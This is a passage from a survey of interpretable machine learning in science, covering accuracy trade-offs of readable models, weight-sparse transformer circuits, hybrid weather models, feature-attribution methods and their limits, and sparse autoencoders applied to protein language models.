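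Noise enlarges the set of models whose error is within ε of the best. Suppose two diagnostic models are wrong for 5% and 10% of patients, and random recording errors then make 30% of the recorded diagnoses wrong. A model with a true error of e now appears wrong in 0.3 + 0.4e of cases, so the two models have measured error rates of 32% and 34%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to two, and more models fall within any given ε of the best. Simple models are therefore especially likely to be competitive in fields where the outcome is hard to predict or measure, such as medicine and criminology.

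However, a large Rashomon set makes it harder to treat any one model as the truth. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. He pointed out that, of the 142,506 ways to choose 5 variables from 30, several can give linear models with nearly equal errors. Each model would suggest a different list of important variables, so a scientist who found only one model could easily mistake its list for a discovery.

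The same problem affects additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each variable or pair of variables. Several additive models can predict about equally well and yet show visibly different patterns, as *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes. Correlated inputs are one cause, as in the example of the plant whose two inputs always moved together. But a model that includes pairs has an ambiguity even when the inputs vary independently, because

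xy = (x − 1)(y − 1) + x + y − 1

The left side has only a joint effect of x and y. The right side has a different joint effect, plus a steadily rising separate effect for each variable. The two sides always give the same prediction, so no experiment could favour one of them, but their plots look different. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) reviews several ambiguities of this general kind and recommends restraint in calling such models interpretable. Researchers can agree on a convention, such as requiring every joint effect to average zero, but this gives them no evidence about nature.

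### Tables of meaningful variables

Additive models are the main readable competitors on tables of data. They have the form

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

where a reader can plot each part as a curve, or as a surface for a pair of variables. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from many tiny decision trees. It takes the variables in turn, fits a small tree on one variable to the remaining error, and repeats this thousands of times. Because each tree uses only one variable, the program can then add all the trees for that variable into a single curve. Ordinary boosted trees also correct the remaining error step by step, but each tree can use many variables, so nobody can reduce the result to a few plots.

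Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This contradicts the view that only opaque models can be highly accurate. The additive models may still have been less accurate than the best opaque model on some datasets, and the gap on a particular problem could be large even if the average gap is small.

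Older results support this. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones across a well-known collection of datasets. Whether the remaining few per cent matter depends on the purpose. They could matter a great deal to a hospital that screens a million people, but little to a biologist choosing which variables to test experimentally.

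Readable models also differ greatly from one another in performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine readable methods on 137 datasets with a numerical outcome and seven on 79 datasets with a yes-or-no outcome. For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (using PySR) predicted best, and plain linear models were among the worst. For yes-or-no outcomes, explainable boosting machines were slightly ahead, but most of the methods overlapped so much that there was no stable ranking. A researcher who tries only a linear regression could therefore conclude that readability sacrifices a lot of accuracy, when a different readable model would have done better.

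Billa and colleagues tested no opaque models, so their study cannot directly measure how much performance is lost by using readable ones. They also excluded artificial datasets, many of which come from exact physical equations and would have favoured symbolic regression. They limited decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees can have hundreds or thousands of branching points and become unreadable.

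A finding that additive models keep up with the common methods of 2024 may not hold against newer opaque models. Boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). But foundation models for tables, which learn from many other tables before they are applied to a new one, now tend to do best on smaller datasets with few categorical variables. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, an article in the newsletter Mindful Modeler, still recommends boosted trees for yes-or-no problems with more than about 44,000 rows.

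### Weight-sparse language models

Text has no columns with fixed meanings, and no additive model performs nearly as well on it as a modern language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead tried to make the language model itself easier to interpret. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, with nearly all their weights at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

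Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number it keeps over about the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 in 1,000 weights remain nonzero. The program also limits nonzero activations to about a quarter of the total at any point.

The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other internal units, called a circuit, that could do the task to a set standard with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling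 only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another responds differently to single and double marks, and a later component copies the type of mark to the end of the text. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The average weakens as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that a long list would make the model misjudge the depth. It did, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood something about how the model works.

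Gao and colleagues found that setting more of a model's weights to zero, with the total number of weights fixed, made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits became smaller and the predictions improved. A larger sparse model can therefore recover some of the lost capability without becoming harder to interpret. So far this has worked only up to tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the researchers say that going further while preserving interpretability is an open challenge.

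Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Most of a sparse model's weights are zero, but graphics processors are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for this performs about 989 trillion operations a second, while the hardware for everything else performs about 60 trillion. When the nonzero weights are scattered, the chip must either multiply many zeros or use its slower hardware. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

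### Are the smaller circuits real?

Extra compute is worthwhile only if the circuits describe what the model does. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, only some did, and by a smaller margin.

Drori then used the same search on a nonsense task, in which the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 units, so the search found the real behaviour more easily, but it could also assemble a circuit for a behaviour the model did not have.

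Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by copying the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not simply choosing the opposite of the second. In 77 of 100 searches, Drori found a circuit that did well enough on the original examples, but many of these circuits were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence.

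These results are evidence against the search method, but they leave open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile. Drori also disabled units by setting them to zero instead of to their average. Using the average may be more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 units even for the task of matching a pronoun to a name. The reported gain in readability therefore depends partly on how researchers isolate a circuit in the model.

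Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits and examined single weights. They disabled one weight at a time, recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. For one weight, the affected words clustered around verbs of speech, such as "called" and "shouted". To test a rule, they disabled the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applied. Let r be the share of the lost performance that came back, and r′ the share that came back when they restored the weight only where the rule did not apply. The score was

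min(r, 1 − r′)

A weight passed if its score was reliably at least 0.75 on fresh text and its rule applied to at most half of all positions. The second condition excludes rules such as "everywhere", which would otherwise pass without explaining anything.

In Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that worked. The fairest comparison is between two models from Drori with the same design and training text, where the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparse training clearly helped, but even in the best model most of the nonzero weights had no such description.

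Later sparse models are also either small or less sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and says the model's limited capacity restricts what researchers can find in it. The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) have about 416 million weights in total and work on mathematical proofs, but at least a tenth of their weights are nonzero.

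Researchers have also looked for approaches that don't require training an interpretable model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts with an existing model and removes most of the links through which it passes information between words, while trying to preserve performance. On two tasks with the language model GPT-2, only about 40–50% of the most important components were the same before and after. The sparse version may be a good, readable replacement for the original, but an explanation of it would only partly apply to the original. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons of ordinary dense models already divide up the computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. If so, researchers may be able to trace some circuits without training a special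 model.

### Weather models

In weather forecasting, scientists can keep the part of a model they already understand and train only the rest. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes, solves the equations for air and heat moving between them, and uses approximate rules for anything smaller than a box, including many clouds. NeuralGCM, which Dmitrii Kochkov, Stephan Hoyer and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the equations for large-scale motion and replaces the approximate rules with a neural network. GraphCast and GenCast, from Google DeepMind, learn the whole forecast from past weather.

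In 2024, Kochkov and his colleagues reported that NeuralGCM was competitive with fully learned models for forecasts of one to ten days. For forecasts of up to 15 days, it was also competitive with the ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. GenCast, a fully learned model, beat the same ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures the same year. The two studies used different box sizes and test years, so their results can be compared only roughly, but GenCast seems slightly better. In 2025 Google announced a newer learned model, WeatherNext 2, and said it improved on its predecessor for 99.9% of the variables and forecast times tested.

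Keeping the equations therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, if at all, and it has some scientific benefits. NeuralGCM's forecasts followed the physical relation between wind and pressure more closely than GraphCast's did, and the model could simulate several decades of climate when given sea temperatures. But understanding the equations explains only part of the model, because its neural network is still opaque. Its makers also say that it does not extrapolate to climates very different from today's.

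### When to expect a real cost

Readable models are usually less accurate on raw inputs, such as pixels. A column headed "age" means the same thing in every row because someone has already decided what to measure. But the same pixel may show a wing in one photograph and a branch in the next, so a curve relating its brightness to the species of bird would be almost useless. A model has to combine many pixels to form features worth naming, and most of the opacity arises in that step. In concept models, a large network combines the pixels before the readable part begins.

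Interactions among many variables are another cause of lost accuracy. Suppose a plant grows taller when an odd number of three genes is active, and each gene is active in half the plants, independently of the others. Because no single gene or pair of genes helps predict height, an additive model limited to single variables and pairs would explain none of the variation, while a decision tree that split on all three genes would explain all of it. Real data are rarely so extreme, but with 1,000 variables there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million triples. If thousands of these each have a small effect, leaving them out reduces accuracy and including them makes the model impossible to read.

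A readable model is also more likely to fall behind when there are a lot of data. For a linear model fitted to n examples, the error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

b + σ²k/n

where b is the error from what the model leaves out, k is the number of weights and σ² measures the noise. Take σ² = 1, and compare a simple model with b = 0.01 and k = 10 to a complex one with b = 0 and k = 510. With 1,000 examples, the simple model's extra error is 0.02 and the complex model's is 0.51. With a million examples, the figures are about 0.01 and 0.0005. The complex model overtakes the simple one at 50,000 examples. A pretrained model can break this rule, because it brings information from other data and may do well with few new examples. Even then, size alone guarantees nothing, and some foundation models for single cells do no better than simple baselines (below).

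### Computation and human labour

Making a model readable can lower its accuracy, require more computation or take more of people's time, and researchers can often reduce one of these drawbacks by accepting more of another. The wider sparse models gain accuracy through extra computation. De Santis and colleagues saved human labour by having GPT-4.1 name and label their concepts, but some of the names were wrong. Comparing accuracy alone may therefore miss most of the drawbacks, just as the early results for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks looked less impressive once both kinds of network had the same budget.

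For tabular data, the extra computation is usually manageable. Billa and colleagues use the term "interpretability tax" for the significantly longer training time of methods that explicitly search for a small structure. A program that looks for the best small decision tree must compare many trees, whereas an ordinary tree program picks one good question at a time. Even so, they limited the final training of each model to 300 seconds on a single processor core. The extra computation becomes impractical when it multiplies the amount needed to train a large language model by hundreds.

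Human labour is harder to measure and easier to overlook. Someone has to label bone spurs in thousands of X-rays, choose the library of terms for an equation, or write the physical part of a weather model. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand, which they chose because they looked simple. At that rate, interpreting the circuits for all 20 of their test tasks would take about a working month, and those tasks cover a tiny part of what even a small model can do.

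Supporters of readable models acknowledge these drawbacks. Rudin accepts that building an interpretable model can take a lot of computation and expert knowledge, but thinks the effort is justified when decisions seriously affect people. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, says that sparse weights come at "a terrible cost" in training. On the other side, Breiman conceded that his random forests were nearly impossible to interpret, and some specialists in explaining opaque models advise against using one unnecessarily. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a decision tree, moving on to additive models, and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance.

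That procedure can also reveal something about the phenomenon. If boosted trees beat a well-tuned additive model by a wide margin on new data, the variables probably interact in ways that the additive model's single-variable and pairwise terms cannot express. A scientist could look for the missing interaction and add it to the additive model. If the two predict equally well, the boosted trees are harder to read without being more accurate.

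## Scoring which inputs mattered

If an opaque model predicts much better than any readable one, scientists can keep it and try to explain it after training. The most common post-hoc explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each input contributed to one output. For a photograph, the scores form a map of the influential pixels, often called a saliency map. For a stretch of DNA, there is one score per letter. P-NET's ranking of cancer genes came from such scores.

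Most scores depend on a comparison. If a model gives a smoker a 12% risk of heart disease, how much smoking contributed depends on whether the smoker is compared with a non-smoker or an average patient. The input used for comparison is called the reference. For images, it is often an all-black image.

### Three ways to calculate a score

Shapley values come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed in combination. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and its output for the reference. Imagine starting from the reference and switching the inputs to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output changes at each switch. The changes depend on the order, so the Shapley value of input i is the average over every possible order:

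φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million sets for which to compute v, so programs usually estimate the result. The best-known family of methods for this is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017.

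Integrated gradients, also from 2017, uses slopes instead. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference x̄ to the actual input x, averages the slope of the output with respect to input i along the way, and multiplies this by the distance that input i has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

This is much cheaper than trying every set, but it works only for models that have slopes, such as neural networks.

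Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between f(x) and f(x̄), but they can divide that total differently. For f = a²b, with a = b = 1 and a reference of zero, neither input has any effect while the other is zero, so the Shapley values are ½ and ½. Integrated gradients average the slopes along the straight path from the reference, where a and b both equal α. The slopes are 2α² for a and α² for b, which average to ⅔ and ⅓ as α goes from 0 to 1. Both answers are valid because the two methods define a contribution differently.

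In-silico mutagenesis is the simplest method and is common in genetics. The program changes one DNA letter, runs the model again and records the change in output:

Δ(i, n) = f(x with letter i changed to n) − f(x)

Each position has three possible replacements, so a sequence of 1,000 letters needs 3,000 extra runs of the model. The scores are easy to understand but can miss sites that back each other up. Suppose a protein can attach at either of two sites and needs only one. Destroying either site alone changes nothing, so both score zero, although destroying both would prevent the protein from attaching. Shapley values would give each site half the credit, because they include cases in which the other site is missing.

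### Two models with the same predictions

Suppose that inputs a and b are always equal in the data, like a length that someone has recorded twice. One model outputs a and another outputs (a + b)/2. Like the two versions of the plant model, they make identical predictions on such data. At a = b = 1 with a reference of zero, the Shapley value of a is

φ_a = ½[f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½[f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

For the model that outputs a, both differences are 1, so a scores 1 and b scores 0. For the model that outputs the average, every difference is ½, so each input scores ½. Integrated gradients gives the same scores, and so does setting one input at a time back to zero.

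These scores describe both models correctly, but not the phenomenon. If the outcome in nature depended only on b, either set would mislead a scientist who trusted it. The calculation also uses f(1,0) and f(0,1), the outputs for input combinations that never occur in the data.

### Discoveries in which attribution played a part

Cells control their genes partly through transcription factors, proteins that attach to short patterns of DNA letters called motifs. Biologists knew many motifs but not how their arrangement affects binding. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) describes BPNet, a network trained on binding data for four such proteins in mouse stem cells. It predicts how strongly each protein binds at every position in a 1,000-letter stretch of DNA. On chromosomes held back from training, it located strong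 binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did.

They scored every letter with an extended version of DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference sequence and passes the differences back through the layers. Stretches with high scores often matched known motifs. A second program grouped these stretches from across the genome into 51 patterns, 18 of which were unusually long. Most of the long ones overlapped repeated sequences, often the remains of virus-like elements that had copied themselves around the genome. The copies are nearly identical from end to end, so counting letters makes the whole sequence look important, but the scores picked out the shorter parts that the network used to predict binding.

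Avsec and colleagues used the network in place of an experiment, varying the distance between pairs of motifs and recording how the predicted binding changed. They found that the protein Nanog binds better when motifs are about 10.5 letters apart, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. They also found that one protein often helps another bind more than the other helps it. They tested this unequal cooperation by changing single letters in the DNA of living cells with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, and the results supported it.

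Further evidence came from an existing experiment in which biologists had removed one of the proteins, either Oct4 or Sox2, from cells. The regions where DNA became more or less accessible contained more of the motifs ranked highly by BPNet than of those ranked highly by two older programs, MEME and HOMER. Because these experiments changed the cells themselves, they are evidence about gene control as well as about the network.

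In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used attribution to look for antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds for effects on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells, then trained graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, on the results. The networks made predictions for about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, a search removed pieces of the molecule while checking that the predicted activity stayed high. This left a substructure that was enough on its own for the network to predict antibiotic activity.

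Wong and his colleagues grouped compounds by these substructures and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The active ones came disproportionately from the groups the search had identified. One group worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, and bacteria did not readily become resistant to it. It also reduced infections in mice.

A review, *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, contrasts this with halicin, an antibiotic that an earlier network had found without any explanation. It describes the move to explainable models as a pivotal step towards drugs that doctors can use. The substructures helped chemists think about a whole class of compounds at once, but they show only which part of a molecule the network's prediction depended on. Chemists still have to find out by experiment how that part harms a bacterium.

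The sensitivity score behind the knot-theory result was simpler. Alex Davies and his colleagues took the slope of the network's error L with respect to each geometric quantity and averaged its size over N knots:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σ_x |∂L/∂xᵢ|

This score uses no reference and describes the network's behaviour across many knots instead of one. The researchers repeated the training ten times to see how much the scores varied. The three quantities that stood out led the mathematicians to the natural slope, and then to a theorem whose proof does not depend on the scores.

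A strong example of in-silico mutagenesis comes from a 2025 test of AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind model that reads up to a million DNA letters. The model was trained on standard human and mouse genomes, not on patients' mutations. Its developers gave it mutations that occur near the gene *TAL1* in some patients with an aggressive leukaemia, and it predicted that they would increase the gene's activity. Changing the letters one by one showed that the prediction depended on a new binding site, created by mutation, for a protein called MYB. Biologists had established this mechanism in 2014 by studying leukaemia cells, so AlphaGenome rediscovered it. The test was still demanding, because the model had to link a change of a few letters to a gene some distance away, and the scores had to identify the right protein.

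### Randomised networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that judging saliency maps by whether they look sensible, as researchers largely used to do, can be misleading. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. A map that stays the same after such changes cannot explain what the original network learned.

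Plain gradients, which are the slope of the output with respect to each pixel, passed both tests. GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from slopes at a late layer, also passed both. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using a trained network.

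Randomising the weights scrambled the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients, but a person could still see the outline of the bird in the picture. The formula partly explains why the outline remained. It multiplies each average slope by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ, so if the reference is black, every black pixel scores zero for any network. A map of a white digit on a black background must therefore follow the shape of the digit, even if the weights are random.

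Later work changed some of these verdicts. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out the multiplication by the input and found that every method that used unmodified slopes responded to randomised weights, including integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the method behind BPNet's scores. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object and passed. If a picture contains only one object, many methods will highlight it whatever the network has learned, so the pictures may have caused some of the failures in 2018.

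Developers now use these checks on new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its method, which scores patterns at different scales instead of single pixels, passed the weight test on 1,000 photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that a network designed to show which image patches it uses also passed. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

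### Geoscience problems with known answers

For most real images, nobody knows what the correct scores are. Antonios Mamalakis, Imme Ebert-Uphoff and Elizabeth Barnes dealt with this in 2022 by inventing a problem for which they could calculate them. They simulated maps of sea-surface temperature and defined the outcome as

y = Σᵢ Cᵢ(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is how far the temperature at place i is from its average, and Cᵢ is a known curve for that place. The true contribution of each place is then Cᵢ(xᵢ). They trained a network to predict y very accurately and compared several attribution methods with the true contributions.

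Plain gradients did badly, while integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the slope by the input did much better. If Cᵢ is 2xᵢ and the temperature is 3 degrees below average, the contribution is −6, but the slope is 2. A slope shows how the output would respond to a small change in the input, not how much the current value contributed. The benchmark tested for contributions, so plain gradients failed it even though they had passed the 2018 checks.

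The network could also cause some of the errors. Neighbouring parts of the ocean have similar temperatures, so a network could predict y well while relying on slightly different places from those in the formula, as in the example with a and b. An attribution method that described this network perfectly would still score lower for not matching the formula.

In further tests on networks designed for images, Mamalakis and his colleagues found that some methods could not tell positive contributions from negative ones. Methods that multiply by the input also ignored places where the input was zero, even when the zero was informative. In 2023 they showed that different references gave substantially different scores for a network trained to estimate global warming from maps of annual temperature. Comparing a map from 2050 with the climate before industrialisation answers a different scientific question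 from comparing it with the climate of recent decades.

### Retrained models

In a more recent preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) tested SHAP by training models repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, and checking whether the inputs kept their order of importance. By their criterion, the rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their central argument is that if two models in the Rashomon set rank income and debt in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both.

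Boosted trees are especially prone to this. The first tree to use one of two correlated inputs takes up much of the information that they share, which leaves less for the other. In an idealised version of the process, the ratio between their scores is

1/(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.9, one of two equally useful inputs scores about five times as high as the other, and the next training run could reverse them. Random forests, which train their trees separately, come much closer to treating the two inputs equally.

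Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from many models, and give the number required as

M = 2.71 σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the average gap between two inputs' scores and σ is how much that gap typically varies from run to run. If σ is three times Δ, about 25 models are enough to rank the two inputs correctly roughly 95% of the time. If the inputs are equally useful to the models, Δ is zero and no number of models will separate them, so the method reports a tie. The tie means only that training does not favour either input, and one of them might still have no effect in nature.

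### What the impossibility result rules out

A further limit applies to the scores of a single trained model, and averaging does not help with it. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this limit for methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. The proof also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough that behaviour close to one input can change without affecting the output at that input or at the reference. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition.

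Two models can give an input the same score but respond differently when that input changes. In the model f(x) = x, the input has a score of 1 at x = 1 with a reference of zero. Adding the term 2x − 2x² gives a new model, 3x − 2x². The added term is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, so by completeness its score is zero, and by linearity the total score is still 1. But if x rises to 1.1, the original model's output rises to 1.1, while the new model's output falls to 0.88. A doctor who knew only that a drug's dose had a score of 1 could not tell whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the prediction.

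Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for questions like this one, a rule based on the scores can do no better than random guessing over such a family of models. Any gain in detecting real effects brings at least as many false alarms. This limits what the scores can guarantee. They may still be informative for a particular network, but a scientist would need other evidence to know that.

The theorem leaves several options open. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so the scores show which way the output will move. For very small changes, a plain gradient gives the answer, and the theorem does not apply to the gradient because it is not a complete attribution method. For larger changes, the scientist can rerun the model with the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs of this kind can outperform more complex attribution methods. In-silico mutagenesis works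 this way, as did the BPNet experiments on the distance between motifs.

### When scores are worth following up

Mengaldo requires that attribution scores used in science be accurate about the model, be reproducible, and make sense to specialists in terms of what they already know. He also assumes that the model has learned causal relationships, and warns that scientists could otherwise waste effort explaining a coincidence. None of the tests above can confirm that assumption, because they examine the model and not the phenomenon.

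*Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) argues that explanations are more likely to reflect the causes of a disease if several independent models agree on them. This is reasonable if the models learned from different hospitals' data. If they all learned from the same scans, they could agree because they all rely on the same mark left by the scanner.

Attribution is most useful when the inputs already mean something to specialists. A chemist can make a compound containing a highlighted substructure, and a mathematician can define a new quantity from three highlighted ones. A bright patch on a saliency map of an eye image is harder to use, because the network might be responding to the width of a blood vessel, its colour or something else in the same place. To turn the patch into a hypothesis, researchers have to alter each of these features separately and rerun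 the network.

The hypothesis also needs a test that does not depend on the model. The quicker that test is, the less reliable the scores have to be. Wong and his colleagues could tolerate many failures among 283 compounds because each laboratory test was quick compared with developing a drug. If each test were a ten-year clinical trial, the same failure rate would make the scores almost useless.

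Even a good success rate may have little to do with the scores. A biologist who tests the 20 highest-scoring genes and confirms eight should also test 20 genes chosen by a simpler method, such as correlation with the disease. If eight of those are also confirmed, the scores have not improved the success rate. BPNet's motifs passed this kind of comparison against MEME and HOMER.

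## Reading the internal features of scientific foundation models

Attribution methods score only a model's inputs. In biology and physics, the inputs to foundation models are individual DNA letters or amino acids, or grids of numbers. Anything these models have learned about genes or fluids is in the activations between input and output. Researchers have therefore begun to search these activations for features, which are patterns that each stand for one property of the input. A model trained on millions of proteins might contain a feature for a property that no biologist has described.

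### Superposition

Single neurons are the obvious place to start, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a neuron in an image model that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so several concepts share each neuron. If every concept needed its own neuron, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. It can represent more by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular combination of activations across many neurons.

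Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts with three evenly spaced directions:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the concept's direction, adding the products and turning any negative result into zero. When only concept 1 is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three results are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. But the second neuron is positive for concept 2 and negative for concept 3, so anyone who studied only that neuron would think it mixed the two. When concepts 1 and 2 occur together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts register at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

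Saha and colleagues could separate two quantities in two neurons by rotating or stretching the activations. This cannot separate three concepts in two neurons, because the transformed activations would still be only two numbers. A method for undoing superposition has to output more numbers than it takes in, and it needs some other rule for determining them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder uses the rule that only a few features should be active at a time. It is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study, whose own weights stay fixed. Let x be the list of activations for one piece of input, such as one amino acid. The encoder turns x into a list of feature activations z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

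z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x′ = Dz + b

Here b is a baseline set of activations, W has one row of weights for each feature, c sets how easily each feature activates, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and λ sets the penalty on the size of z.

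Without the penalty, the list would not be unique even in the small example. The directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero, so (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the activations (1, 0) exactly. Their totals are 1, 4 and 7, so the penalty is smallest for the list with one active feature.

The penalty also shrinks the features that should be active. With one feature of strength 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. Many newer versions therefore drop the penalty, keep the k largest features for each input, and set the rest to zero.

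### Naming and testing a feature

After training, a feature is a numbered column of D with no name. If experts have annotated the data, a program can check how well the feature's activation predicts a given annotation. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that the feature activates more strongly at a random position with the annotation than at a random position without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

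If there are no annotations, a language model can propose a description from examples, as GPT-4.1 did for De Santis and colleagues. Another language model then tests the description by using it to predict where the feature will activate in new examples. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) show how this test can fail for rare features. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles but activates on only about 1 word in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 words has about a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case it cannot test the description.

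A good description still doesn't show that the model uses the feature. To find out, researchers replace the feature's activation z_j with a value v of their choice,

x_new = x + (v − z_j) d_j

where d_j is the feature's direction, and run the rest of the model. Setting v to zero ablates the feature, and setting it high steers the model towards whatever the feature represents. If ablating a supposed binding-site feature worsens predictions at binding sites and nowhere else, the name is probably right and the model probably relies on it.

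In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn that even when changing a component has a clear effect, its role can remain uncertain, because the rest of the system reacts to the change. They compare this with experiments on zebra finches. Silencing one song region of the brain disrupts singing immediately, but birds recover from permanent damage to the same region. Other parts of a neural network can likewise compensate for an ablated component. Hu, Jiang and colleagues also treat a mechanism found in a model as only a source of hypotheses about the world.

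### Proteins

Most of the early scientific work used the protein language model ESM-2. Elana Simon and James Zou's InterPLM, published in *Nature Methods* in 2025, found features that matched annotations for binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, and far fewer single neurons that did. It also used features to suggest labels missing from protein databases. InterProt trained simple linear models on the features to find which ones predicted properties such as stability at high temperatures. In *PNAS* in 2025, Onkar Gujral, Bonnie Berger and colleagues reported features that matched particular protein families and functions.

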